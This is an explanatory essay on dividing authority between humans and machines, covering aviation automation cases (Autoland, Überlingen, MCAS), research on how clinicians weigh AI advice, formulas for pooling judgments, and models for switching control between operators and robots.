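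Emergency autoland is designed to land an aircraft when its pilot can't. Garmin's version can start when anyone on board presses a button, when the pilot hasn't touched the controls for some time, or when the cabin loses pressure. It then picks an airport, flies there, broadcasts its intentions by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. More than 2,500 aircraft had it by October 2026, according to a company figure cited in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026). *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded use in a real emergency.

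That use was on 20 December 2025, when a King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing out of Aspen, Colorado, and the system took over. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that both pilots put on oxygen masks and stayed conscious. They could have taken back control, but they left the system on because there was icing and cloud over the mountains and they didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure. They monitored the system until it had landed the aircraft near Denver.

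The automatic broadcasts wrongly announced "pilot incapacitation", and the tower treated the aircraft as having no working radio. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, also said the pilot had lost contact with controllers, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025). The operator called the system's function "all-or-nothing" and said the crew had tried to communicate within its constraints. The pilots could take over completely or leave everything to the machine, but they couldn't easily keep the automatic landing and handle the radio themselves.

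### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. Both aircraft had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system. Autonomy Global's *ACAS X Takes Aviation Safety to a Higher Level* explains that TCAS shows pilots nearby aircraft and alerts them when one comes close. If a collision threatens, TCAS instructs the pilots to climb or descend, and the systems on the two aircraft coordinate to give opposite instructions.

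According to the German investigators' 2004 report, a single controller in Zurich, working two stations, noticed the conflict late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed the TCAS instruction. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that TCAS had instructed them to climb, but the controller repeated the order to descend and the crew followed it. The controller didn't know what instructions TCAS had given either crew. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio, but the controller missed the message.

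The Tupolev's crew had no clear rule for whether TCAS or the controller took priority. Their operating manual described the controller's instructions as the main protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid, while other guidance forbade manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction. The investigators called the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory. The danger arose because one crew followed TCAS while the other followed the controller, and it would have been safer for both to follow the same source, whichever it was.

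In November 2003, the UN aviation agency ICAO made explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller orders the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports such an instruction, the controller must stop directing that aircraft until the conflict is over. The pilot still flies the manoeuvre, but TCAS, rather than the controller, chooses it. The rule makes sense because the two aircraft's TCAS units coordinate directly and update faster than a controller's radar, but it works only if both crews comply. A later version of the software can reverse its instructions when one crew flies the wrong way.

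### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at steep angles to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. If a sensor measured too steep an angle while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

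On Lion Air Flight 610, on 29 October 2018, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high. According to the Indonesian investigators' 2019 report, the captain raised the nose with the trim switches, which stopped MCAS, but it started again five seconds after each correction. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The previous crew to fly the aircraft had encountered the same fault, cut power to the trim motor and landed safely. Boeing hadn't described MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

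Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a false activation, but the Indonesian investigators found that this assumption was wrong. In terms of the cost rule, Boeing relied on pilots to limit the harm from a false intervention without telling them what they might have to correct. Boeing also set no limit on how often MCAS could act, so small movements could add up to one the pilots couldn't overcome by pulling back.

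The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 knew about MCAS when a sensor failed on 10 March 2019. They cut power to the trim motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel. The electric trim later came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. In their final report, published in 2022, the Ethiopian investigators attributed the crash to MCAS. The NTSB and its French counterpart agreed that MCAS played a central part but objected that the investigators had said too little about the crew's actions, such as leaving the engines at take-off thrust.

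The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020 after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and its action is limited so that the pilots can counter it with the control column alone. The FAA also required pilots to train for MCAS failures in a simulator.

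## The machine advises and the human decides, or both judgments are pooled

A machine that only advises can't force its mistakes on people as MCAS did, because a wrong recommendation has no effect unless the person accepts it. But the person has to tell good advice from bad, often on questions where the machine is more accurate. An alternative is to combine both judgments with a formula, so that neither the person nor the machine decides alone.

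### Before or after the person commits

If the machine gives its recommendation first, the person may notice something they would otherwise have missed, but may also stop looking for other answers. If the person has to answer first and can revise afterwards, the machine can't influence that first judgment.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared having the doctor go first with having the AI go first. They gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases each and a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse the case, compare its answer with the doctor's and criticise both. The doctors averaged 75% without AI, 82% when they consulted it after answering, and 85% when the AI went first. The difference between the two orders could be chance, because the researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. On the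 final diagnosis and next steps, the parts a doctor would act on, the AI-first group did 8.9% better. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of the doctors who used it.

An earlier trial with the same cases found no significant benefit from an ordinary chatbot. Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative design for the improvement, but their doctors also had more experience with AI. Their preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), reports that 8% of the doctors had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

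The order also affected the AI. When doctors answered first, they pasted their diagnoses in with the case, and the instructions told the AI to analyse the case independently before considering them. But in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it hadn't seen them. A list that copies the doctor's diagnoses is of little use as a check on them. Designers could avoid this by having the AI answer before it receives the doctor's diagnoses, even if the doctor still answers before seeing the AI's list.

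In most research, the person answers before seeing the machine's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, counts 20 studies with several steps and only 4 in which people had the advice while deciding. Researchers need a first answer to measure whether the advice changed it, so they have less evidence about tools that people consult from the start.

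### Advice only when it is needed

A machine can also be set up to give input only when it flags a case. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was above a set level, the case went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this triple reading did better than conventional reading.

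Another option is to show advice only to people who are unsure. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's group at Harvard. The AI read chest X-rays more accurately than 78% of the radiologists on one measure, but giving them its results didn't improve their average accuracy, because they gave the results too little weight. Advice helped most when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident, and uncertain advice did harm. Rajpurkar therefore proposed that the AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, with AI help only when they are unsure. Having the AI read cases alone goes beyond decision support, because the machine then makes the final decision.

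### How much weight people give to advice

When the answer is a number, researchers measure the influence of advice with a simple ratio:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a driver expects a trip to take 60 minutes, the navigation system estimates 40, and the driver settles on 54. The weight the driver gives the advice is (54 − 60) / (40 − 60) = 0.3. It would be 0 if the driver ignored the advice and 1 if the driver adopted it completely.

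*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* gives 0.3 as the typical average, but notes that this figure can mislead. If seven people in ten ignore the advice and three adopt it completely, the average is also 0.3, although nobody moved 30% of the way toward it.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People gave advice a weight of 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested high quality. Even advisers who seemed expert therefore got slightly less weight than people's own guesses.

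The best weight depends on how accurate the two partners are. If their errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the weight that minimises the average squared error is

*w* = σₕ² / (σₕ² + σₘ²)

where σₕ is the typical size of the human's error and σₘ that of the machine's. If they are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the driver is typically off by 10 minutes and the navigation system by 5, it is 0.8, which brings the typical error down to about 4.5 minutes. At the usual weight of 0.3, the typical error is about 7.2 minutes. The driver has gained from the advice but would have done better to adopt it completely.

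### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Many decisions, such as whether to diagnose a fracture, have no middle option, so researchers look at the cases in which the person and the machine disagreed and check which one was right.

| Who was right at first | The person keeps their answer | The person switches |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Correct decision | Over-reliance |
| The machine | Under-reliance | Correct decision |

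Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, use these outcomes to work out when the pair beats both partners. They assume the person always keeps an answer on which both agree. For the pair to beat the machine, the person must then be right in more than half of the disagreements where the person's answer becomes final, which is the same test as for the driver and the car. For the pair to beat the unaided person, the machine must be right in more than half of the disagreements where its answer becomes final.

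Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven medical datasets in which doctors gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and then decided. The AI was simulated in five of the seven. The last two columns below follow from their counts.

| Task | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor with AI | Switched when only the AI was right | Kept their answer when only they were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
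| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |

The pair beat both partners in three of the seven datasets, and in all three the doctors were already slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the doctors fell short of the AI mainly because they rejected most of its good corrections. Doctors who had been right when the AI was wrong kept their answer about 85% of the time or more. Campagner and colleagues' counts therefore point to under-reliance, rather than the "dominance trap" they describe, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

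### Pairs against the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the usual starting point for the wider evidence, is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Its measure, Hedges' *g*, is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (*g* = −0.23). When people chose among fixed options, the gap with the better partner was slightly larger (*g* = −0.27).

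The result depended strongly on which partner was better alone. The pair beat both partners when the human was better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One research team in the sample tested the same set-up on two tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which is less than the 73% they would have scored by always accepting its answer.

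Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. Another possible explanation is that people give every adviser a weight of about 0.3, so they lose little when the adviser is poor and a lot when it is good. If so, the losses will become more common as AI improves, unless people learn to give it more weight.

Newer medical meta-analyses show a similar pattern. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (2025) combined 23 studies and found that clinicians detected 66% of cancers without AI and 79% with it. They also correctly cleared more of the cases without cancer, although the overall improvement was not statistically significant. In *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* (2026), unaided readers found 83% of fractures on CT scans, readers with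 AI found 88%, and AI alone found 89%. Only three studies tested readers with AI, so the last two figures are too close to rank.

Designers have often tried to improve these results by having the machine explain its advice. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) compared advice with and without explanations across 7,706 participants and found that explanations added only a small gain. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger benefits.

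Explanations may work better if people can find out whether the advice was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's meta-analysis and found that only 10 gave participants the correct answers as they went along. With both explanations and this feedback, pairs tended to beat the better partner working alone (*g* = 0.30, though the uncertainty range includes zero). With explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse than that partner (*g* = −0.31). None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain this.

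Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant effect of displaying the AI's confidence. That comparison looked at whether people saw a confidence figure, but the figure is useful only if it is higher when the AI is right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested AIs that were each right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, measured on a scale where 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect. Each increase of 0.1 was associated with a gain of about 2 percentage points over the better partner.

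### Advice in clinical practice

Experiments with written cases or stored images leave out much of medical work. Sweden's MASAI, the largest randomised trial discussed here, took place in a working breast screening programme. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

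*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result for almost 106,000 women assigned to the two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups. Doctors later found cancers that screening had missed in 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. These rates show that the AI design was not substantially worse on this measure, but not that it was better. The AI design also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

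MASAI is good evidence for the whole arrangement, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the advice and how much came from sending difficult cases to two readers. It also had no AI-only group for comparison.

Better decisions also don't always lead to measurably healthier patients. In a large randomised trial reported in NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), a generative AI tool improved the quality of clinicians' decisions but didn't significantly change patients' outcomes in the short term.

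People's use of advice also changes with experience. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported at first, and 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the AI was reliable, or they may have checked it less carefully, as Claude Code's users seem to have done with permission prompts. We can't tell which from the rates of agreement. Patient mortality didn't change.

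### Combining two judgments by formula

To pool two judgments, a formula needs a number from each partner, usually a probability. Suppose a human is 70% sure of option A and a machine is 90% sure of option B. Both are calibrated, which means that answers they give with 70% confidence turn out right 70% of the time, and so on. Their errors are independent, and A and B were equally likely to begin with. The correct way to combine them is then to add their log-odds:

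ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ln(*h* / (1 − *h*)) + ln(*m* / (1 − *m*))

Here *h* and *m* are the probabilities that the human and the machine give to B, and *p* is the combined probability. The human gives B 30% and the machine gives it 90%, so the sum is −0.85 + 2.20 = 1.35, and *p* is about 79%. The calculation is easier in odds, where multiplying 3 to 7 by 9 to 1 gives 27 to 7.

A plain average would give B only 60%. The two methods differ even when the partners agree. If both give B 80%, the average is 80%, but the log-odds formula gives 94%, because two independent pieces of evidence are stronger than one. If the partners saw the same evidence and reasoned in the same way, 80% would be right and 94% would be too high.

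The formula needs a correction when one option is more common than the other. If B is true in only a third of such cases, both partners' estimates already reflect that, so adding their log-odds counts it twice. Subtracting the log-odds of one-third once raises the answer in the example from 79% to about 89%.

Calibration matters even more. If the machine is right only 60% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, the true chance of B in the original example is about 39%, and the pair should choose A.

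Pooling can beat both partners only if their confidence varies from case to case with their chance of being right. The driver and car in the earlier example are right in 80 and 90 of 100 decisions. If they always report 80% and 90% confidence, pooling amounts to machine lead. Now suppose the driver is sure in half the cases and right in 95% of them, and unsure in the other half and right in 65%, which still makes 80 right overall. The formula follows the driver in the first half and the car in the second, which gives 47.5 + 45 = 92.5 correct decisions.

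If the driver's feeling of certainty is unrelated to accuracy, so that the driver is right 80% of the time in both halves, the same rule gets only 40 + 45 = 85 right. Campagner and colleagues cite a similar general result by Peng and colleagues, that a rule using only the partners' overall accuracy can't, in general, beat both of them.

### Pairs of people who share their confidence

The best-known experiment on pooling by confidence used two people. Bahrami and colleagues (2010) briefly showed them the same two displays of striped patches on separate screens. One display contained a patch with slightly stronger contrast, and each person said which display it was in. If they disagreed, they talked for as long as they liked and gave a joint answer, as *Joint perceptual decision-making* describes. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, written by members of the team, reports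 that the joint answers were significantly better than those of the better partner.

Bahrami and colleagues explained the gain with a model in which each person conveys how strong the evidence seems relative to their own uncertainty. If the partners' sensitivities are *s*₁ and *s*₂, the pair's is

(*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2

Two equal partners are therefore about 1.41 times as sensitive together as either is alone. But if one is less than about 0.41 times as sensitive as the other, the pair does worse than the better partner alone, because the model weights both partners' confidence equally.

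*Does interaction matter?* (2014) tested a simpler rule: taking the more confident person's answer without discussion. This worked as well as talking when the partners were about equally reliable, and less well when they weren't. People who talked took account of how credible the other's confidence was. A formula for combining a human's and a machine's judgments can do the same, using records of how often each was right at each level of confidence. Partners who can't exchange numbers may have to signal confidence in other ways, such as holding out longer in a negotiation.

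*How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (2026) describes later experiments by Koriat in which pairs still relied on confidence when it was misleading and did worse than individuals. Confidence can mislead on trick questions, for example, where the people who fall for the trick feel the most certain.

### Pooled medical diagnoses

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) pooled ranked lists of diagnoses for 2,133 written cases. The lists came from about 40,000 answers by doctors and from five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. A diagnosis earned 1 point for first place on a list, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and so on. They multiplied these points by a weight for the accuracy of the source and added them up.

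Suppose the doctor has a weight of 0.4 and the model 0.6. The doctor ranks a lung clot first, while the model ranks pneumonia first and a lung clot second. The clot gets 0.4 from the doctor and 0.3 from the model, so its total of 0.7 beats pneumonia's 0.6. The doctor, though less accurate, has changed the outcome by supporting the model's second choice.

Adding one doctor's diagnoses to a model's improved accuracy for all five models, even though four of them beat the average doctor. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, and a single doctor listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases. Doctors and models also tended to make different mistakes, so their wrong answers were spread over many diagnoses while their support for the correct one added up.

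People who receive advice have much of the same information as a formula, but they use it less well. A formula applies the same weights every time, without favoring a first answer. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 people judge the direction of moving dots with advice from seven artificial agents. They compared each final answer with the best one a person could have given with the same information. Participants gave too much weight to their own judgments and confidence, which hurt them most when they had the best advisers. They did this even after the researchers told them how accurate they and the adviser were.

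### Objections to pooling

One objection to pooling is that a person may know something that a probability can't convey. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that correctly predicts when someone will go to the cinema, until that person breaks a leg. A human who knows about the leg should overrule the formula. In a pooled system, the human can report 99% confidence that the person will stay home, but a pooling formula that has learned from past cases to discount human confidence may still predict a trip to the cinema. Designers can let people override the pooled answer in such cases, but people who weigh advice badly may override it too often.

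Pooling could also create the problem Elish described, if a doctor has to answer for a pooled diagnosis that replaced their own. Zöller and colleagues suggest testing the pooled answer as a recommendation to the doctor in charge. That would keep responsibility clear, but it would bring back the problem of how much weight the doctor gives the advice. They also note that their cases may have left out very common and very rare medical problems, and that the gains they measured are probably an upper limit for real practice.

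Vaccaro and colleagues question whether both partners should make the whole decision. They suggest giving the AI only the parts of a task that it clearly does better. Only three experiments in their meta-analysis divided the work in advance, and their average gain over the better partner (*g* = 0.22) could have been due to chance.

The most basic objection is that people may soon have too little to add. In an August 2026 article in the medical journal JAMA, summarised by epocrates, Emanuel and colleagues argue that AI alone will probably come to provide better care than physicians or "physician-controlled hybrids" at five basic cognitive tasks. Zöller and colleagues' results partly fit this, since adding doctors helped their best model least. But pooling can help even when the human is less accurate than the machine, as long as the human is right in some cases where the machine is wrong and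 the human's confidence helps identify those cases. The models Zöller and colleagues tested are now more than two years old, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment with current ones to find out how many such cases remain.

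## Authority passes to whoever is better placed

Pooling requires both partners to judge every case, even when one is plainly better placed to decide. With authority switching, one partner decides at a time, and control passes to the other when conditions change.

Suppose a driver makes the right choice 95% of the time in the city and 65% on the motorway, while the car makes it 90% of the time on both. Over 50 decisions in each place, the driver alone gets 80 right and the car alone gets 90. If the car takes over at the start of the motorway and hands back at the exit, the pair gets 47.5 + 45 = 92.5 right. The pooling example reached the same total by following the driver only when the driver felt sure. Here the handover depends only on which road the car is on, so nobody has to measure certainty.

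Switching also frees the person for other work. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, give the example of disaster response, where operators have to drive a robot through rubble and tell the rescue team what they see. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, briefly trained plant workers steered robots by hand for hours in protective suits. The robots could have done some of the driving, but the people in charge didn't trust them to.

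Each switch takes time and attention, though, and someone or something has to judge correctly who is better placed. Switching can shut out a partner that has failed, but only once somebody has noticed the failure.

### Who may start a switch

Designers call a system adaptable if only the person can start a transfer of control, adaptive if only the system can, and mixed-initiative if either can. Roboticists also call the first two human-initiative and robot-initiative control.

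An adaptable system lets the person decide who is in control. In a 2016 experiment by Chiou's group, operators who could switch a robot between manual and automatic driving did better in various circumstances than operators restricted to either mode. But an operator may be too busy with a second task to hand over control, and can't do so if the radio link is lost. People also switch for reasons that have little to do with performance. Some operators kept returning to the mode they liked, perhaps because they distrusted the software or enjoyed being in control, and how often they switched was unrelated to how well they did.

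An adaptive system relieves the person of deciding when to switch control, but a person who disagrees with a switch can't undo it. Mixed-initiative control lets each partner make up for the other's lapses. In 2015, Jiang and Arkin defined it broadly to cover anything from steering to choosing mission goals, as long as each partner may step in and seize control. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) uses a narrower definition, in which either the operator or the robot's software may start a change of mode.

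Under mixed initiative, the human and the machine can disagree about who should be in control, so the design needs a rule for settling that too. The simplest rule is that the latest switch stands, which lets each partner undo what the other has just done.

### The steps of a switch

A switch of control begins with a trigger, which can be a drop in measured performance, a sign that the person is drowsy, the press of a button, or arrival at a place such as a motorway exit. The other partner is then told that control is about to change or has just changed. In the handover itself, one partner stops steering and the other starts. Finally, the partners confirm the change so that both know who is in control. Pilots do this aloud, with one saying "you have control" and the other answering "I have control", because otherwise each may assume that the other is flying.

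The trigger needs a margin between the threshold for giving the machine control and the threshold for returning it. Suppose a system gives control to the machine whenever the person's error is above 10 and returns it whenever the error is below 10. Readings of 9, 11, 9 and 11 would then cause a switch every time. If the system instead gives the machine control above 12 and returns it below 8, none of these readings causes a switch, but the system responds more slowly when performance really has dropped. Designers can also average the readings, set a minimum time between switches, or assign each switch a penalty that its expected benefit must exceed.

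### A rule that counts the cost of switching

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) takes the last approach. In its model, a person and a machine share the goal of keeping a task's total cost low. The cost includes errors and effort while either is in control, plus a penalty for each switch. The person's part in a switch adds *h*, for the attention it takes, and the machine's part adds *a*.

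The rule depends on who has control now. A person in control keeps it unless both partners agree to hand it to the machine, which they should do only if the machine would save at least *h* + *a*.

If the machine is in control, there are three possibilities. Let *D* be the extra future cost of leaving the machine in control instead of the person. Measured against a person who already had control, the costs are:

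- the machine keeps control: *D*
- the person overrides the machine: *h* + (1 − *p*)*D*
- both agree to hand over to the person: *h* + *a*

Here *p* is the person's propensity to override, the probability that an override happens when the machine hasn't requested a handover. It is high for an attentive supervisor and low for a tired or very trusting one. With probability 1 − *p* the machine stays in control, so the team still incurs the penalty *D*. An agreed handover always succeeds but adds the machine's penalty *a*.

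Suppose *h* = 3, *a* = 2 and *p* = 0.7.

| *D* | Machine keeps control | Person overrides | Agreed handover | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3.9 | 5 | Machine keeps control |
| 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 | Person overrides |
| 8 | 8 | 5.4 | 5 | Agreed handover |

An override becomes worthwhile when *D* reaches *h*/*p*, which is about 4.29. An agreed handover becomes better than an override when *D* passes *a*/(1 − *p*), which is about 6.67. If the person is more attentive, with *p* at 0.9, the first boundary falls to 3.33 and the second rises to 20, so the person should step in earlier and almost never needs the machine's agreement.

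The switching costs also set the margin needed for control to change hands. In the example, control passes to the person when the person would save 4.29, and returns to the machine only when the machine would save 5. Between those thresholds, whoever has control keeps it.

An override can have the lowest cost only if *p* is at least *h*/(*h* + *a*), which is 0.6 here. Below that value, the published rule can select a handover that costs more than it saves. With *p* = 0.4, for example, it selects an agreed handover once *D* exceeds 3.33, although the handover costs 5. A designer can avoid this by comparing the three costs directly.

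Banik and Hovakimyan suggest estimating *p* from how often the person has overridden the machine. If the estimate is too low, the system should alert the person and not rely on an override. If it stays high, the person may be intervening too much. But a low number of overrides is ambiguous, as it was when the radiologists began to reject fewer of the AI's findings.

They tested the rule in a simulation of a small drone descending to a set height in 30 steps. Both the "human" and the machine were control programs, and the human one corrected errors faster but at greater cost. Over 1,000 runs, the average total cost was 40.5 with the new rule, 43.2 with the human always in control and 45.6 with the machine always in control. A simple rule that called in the human whenever the error passed a threshold had an average cost of 55.3, higher than leaving either one in control throughout. It switched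 less often than the new rule (0.92 times per run against 1.8), so its higher cost probably came from poor timing rather than too many switches.

The savings over the two fixed arrangements are 6% and 11%. The paper's conclusion gives 35% and 47%, which its results don't support. The simulated human's *p* was below the threshold, where the published rule can go wrong, for more than half of the steps, so comparing costs directly might have done slightly better.

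### The Flip Co-op model

The rule comes from an earlier model by the same researchers. *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025) treats authority as part of the system's state, alongside variables such as position and speed. At each step, the human and the machine each either do nothing or act to change who has control. The model works backwards from the end of the task, finding the best choice at each step from how well the rest of the task would go with each partner in control. A switch that looks attractive now may therefore be a mistake because the partners would soon have to reverse it.

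In one simulation, the human removed 9% of the remaining error at each step and the machine 6%, but using the human carried a higher penalty. The best arrangement depended heavily on the propensity to override, *p*. With *p* = 0.4, a machine that began in control kept it throughout. With *p* = 0.55, control moved to the human and returned to the machine near the end. With *p* = 0.7, the human took over at the start.

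In another simulation, a vehicle travelled along a straight road, round a left-hand bend and onto another straight. With one set of costs, the machine drove most of the route, including the bend, and with another set, the human did. The model calculates when to switch control from costs that somebody has to supply, so its results don't show whether people or machines are better at bends. In a real car, those costs would be hard to measure. No people took part in either simulation.

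The researchers also extended the model to partners with different goals. The extension works only if, when the person is in control, both partners agree on how much better or worse things would be with the machine in control. That rules out many real disputes, because partners often disagree about who should be in control.

### Comparing the robot with an expert

Chiou and colleagues built the Expert-guided Mixed-Initiative Control Switcher (EMICS) and tested it with people. A remote operator gives a robot a destination on a map and can drive it with a joypad or let it drive itself. The operator and EMICS can each switch modes at any time.

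The "expert" is a route-planning program that runs in the background. It has a map of the walls but no information about unexpected obstacles or sensor noise, so it gives an optimistic estimate of how fast the robot should be moving towards the destination. EMICS subtracts the robot's actual speed from this ideal speed to get an error, and then smooths it:

*E* = 0.06 × (latest error) + 0.94 × (previous *E*)

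Smoothing the error keeps a brief pause from causing a switch. The robot's limited acceleration caps the error at 0.1 metres per second, and Chiou and colleagues initially set the threshold for switching at 0.07. If the robot stops abruptly, the smoothed error takes about 20 readings to rise from zero to the threshold.

The researchers chose these numbers by replaying recordings of operators from an earlier experiment and looking for the settings that best matched the moments when people had chosen to switch. In a small pilot, the switcher still changed modes far too often, so they replaced the sharp threshold with overlapping categories of small, medium and large error. They also added a rule against switching while the robot is reversing, because the driver is probably trying to get it out of a corner, even though it is making no progress towards its destination.

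The first full trial took place in a simulated arena with 16 people. Artificial sensor noise hampered the robot in some places, and a puzzle distracted the operator in others. Operators finished the course in 374 seconds on average with EMICS, compared with 419 seconds when only they could switch. They also rated the work as less demanding with EMICS, at 33 points against 44 on a standard workload scale. When only the system could switch, they averaged 392 seconds and rated the workload at 29.

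This comparison favours EMICS, because the same people had driven the same course without it seven months earlier and may have improved with practice. EMICS started only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average run, and none for four participants. Some of the benefit may have come from participants knowing that it would step in if they neglected the robot, as several of them suggested.

### The conflict for control

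The advantage disappeared when 12 people drove a real robot through part of a university building, searching offices for hazard signs and for stuffed animals that stood in for victims. Operators took 328 seconds when only they could switch, 350 with EMICS and 366 with manual driving alone. Only the difference between operator-only switching and manual driving was statistically significant.

Chiou and colleagues think the main reason was that people sometimes left the planned path on purpose. Suppose the operator has set the centre of an office as the destination, notices a hazard sign in the corner, and drives the robot over and stops to read it. The planner still gives the speed for driving to the centre, so the error rises and EMICS switches to automatic driving. The robot starts to turn away from the sign, and the operator presses the button to take control back. EMICS resets its average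 and can't switch again for a couple of seconds. If the operator is still reading when that pause ends, the error builds up and EMICS takes over again.

This is a conflict for control, in which the human and the machine repeatedly override each other's choices. A margin doesn't prevent it, because the measured error stays high, rather than flickering, for as long as the person pursues a goal that EMICS has no information about. EMICS relies on the operator being willing to hand over control and on the partner who takes over being able to correct the problem. Neither condition holds when the operator is reading a sign.

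The number of switches fits this explanation. There were about 15 per run with EMICS and 9 without it. EMICS started 3.4 of the 15, and if operators reversed each of those, the switches and reversals together would account for roughly the whole increase. Runs in which EMICS switched more often also took longer. The conflicts may have slowed operators down, or operators who were already struggling may have triggered more switches.

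Later work found the same problem. Rothfuß reports a 2022 experiment in which ten experienced operators carried out a simulated search designed to lure them off the route. They averaged 8.7 conflicts per run with EMICS, and 12 of their 18 collisions happened during a conflict. The experiment was mainly meant to compare EMICS with a version that negotiates before it switches.

Rothfuß describes two earlier attempts to settle such conflicts. In 2010, Mercier and colleagues gave each partner a fixed priority for resources such as the robot's wheels. In 2017, Owan and colleagues gave the partners a limited time to agree, after which fixed priorities applied. Fixed priorities can settle a conflict, but the designer has to foresee which partner should win in each situation. Chiou and colleagues would prefer the switcher to infer what the operator is trying to do, and the rule about reversing is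 a small example of this. A system that recognised the detour to the sign would replace the destination, leaving no error to correct.

### Taking back the wheel

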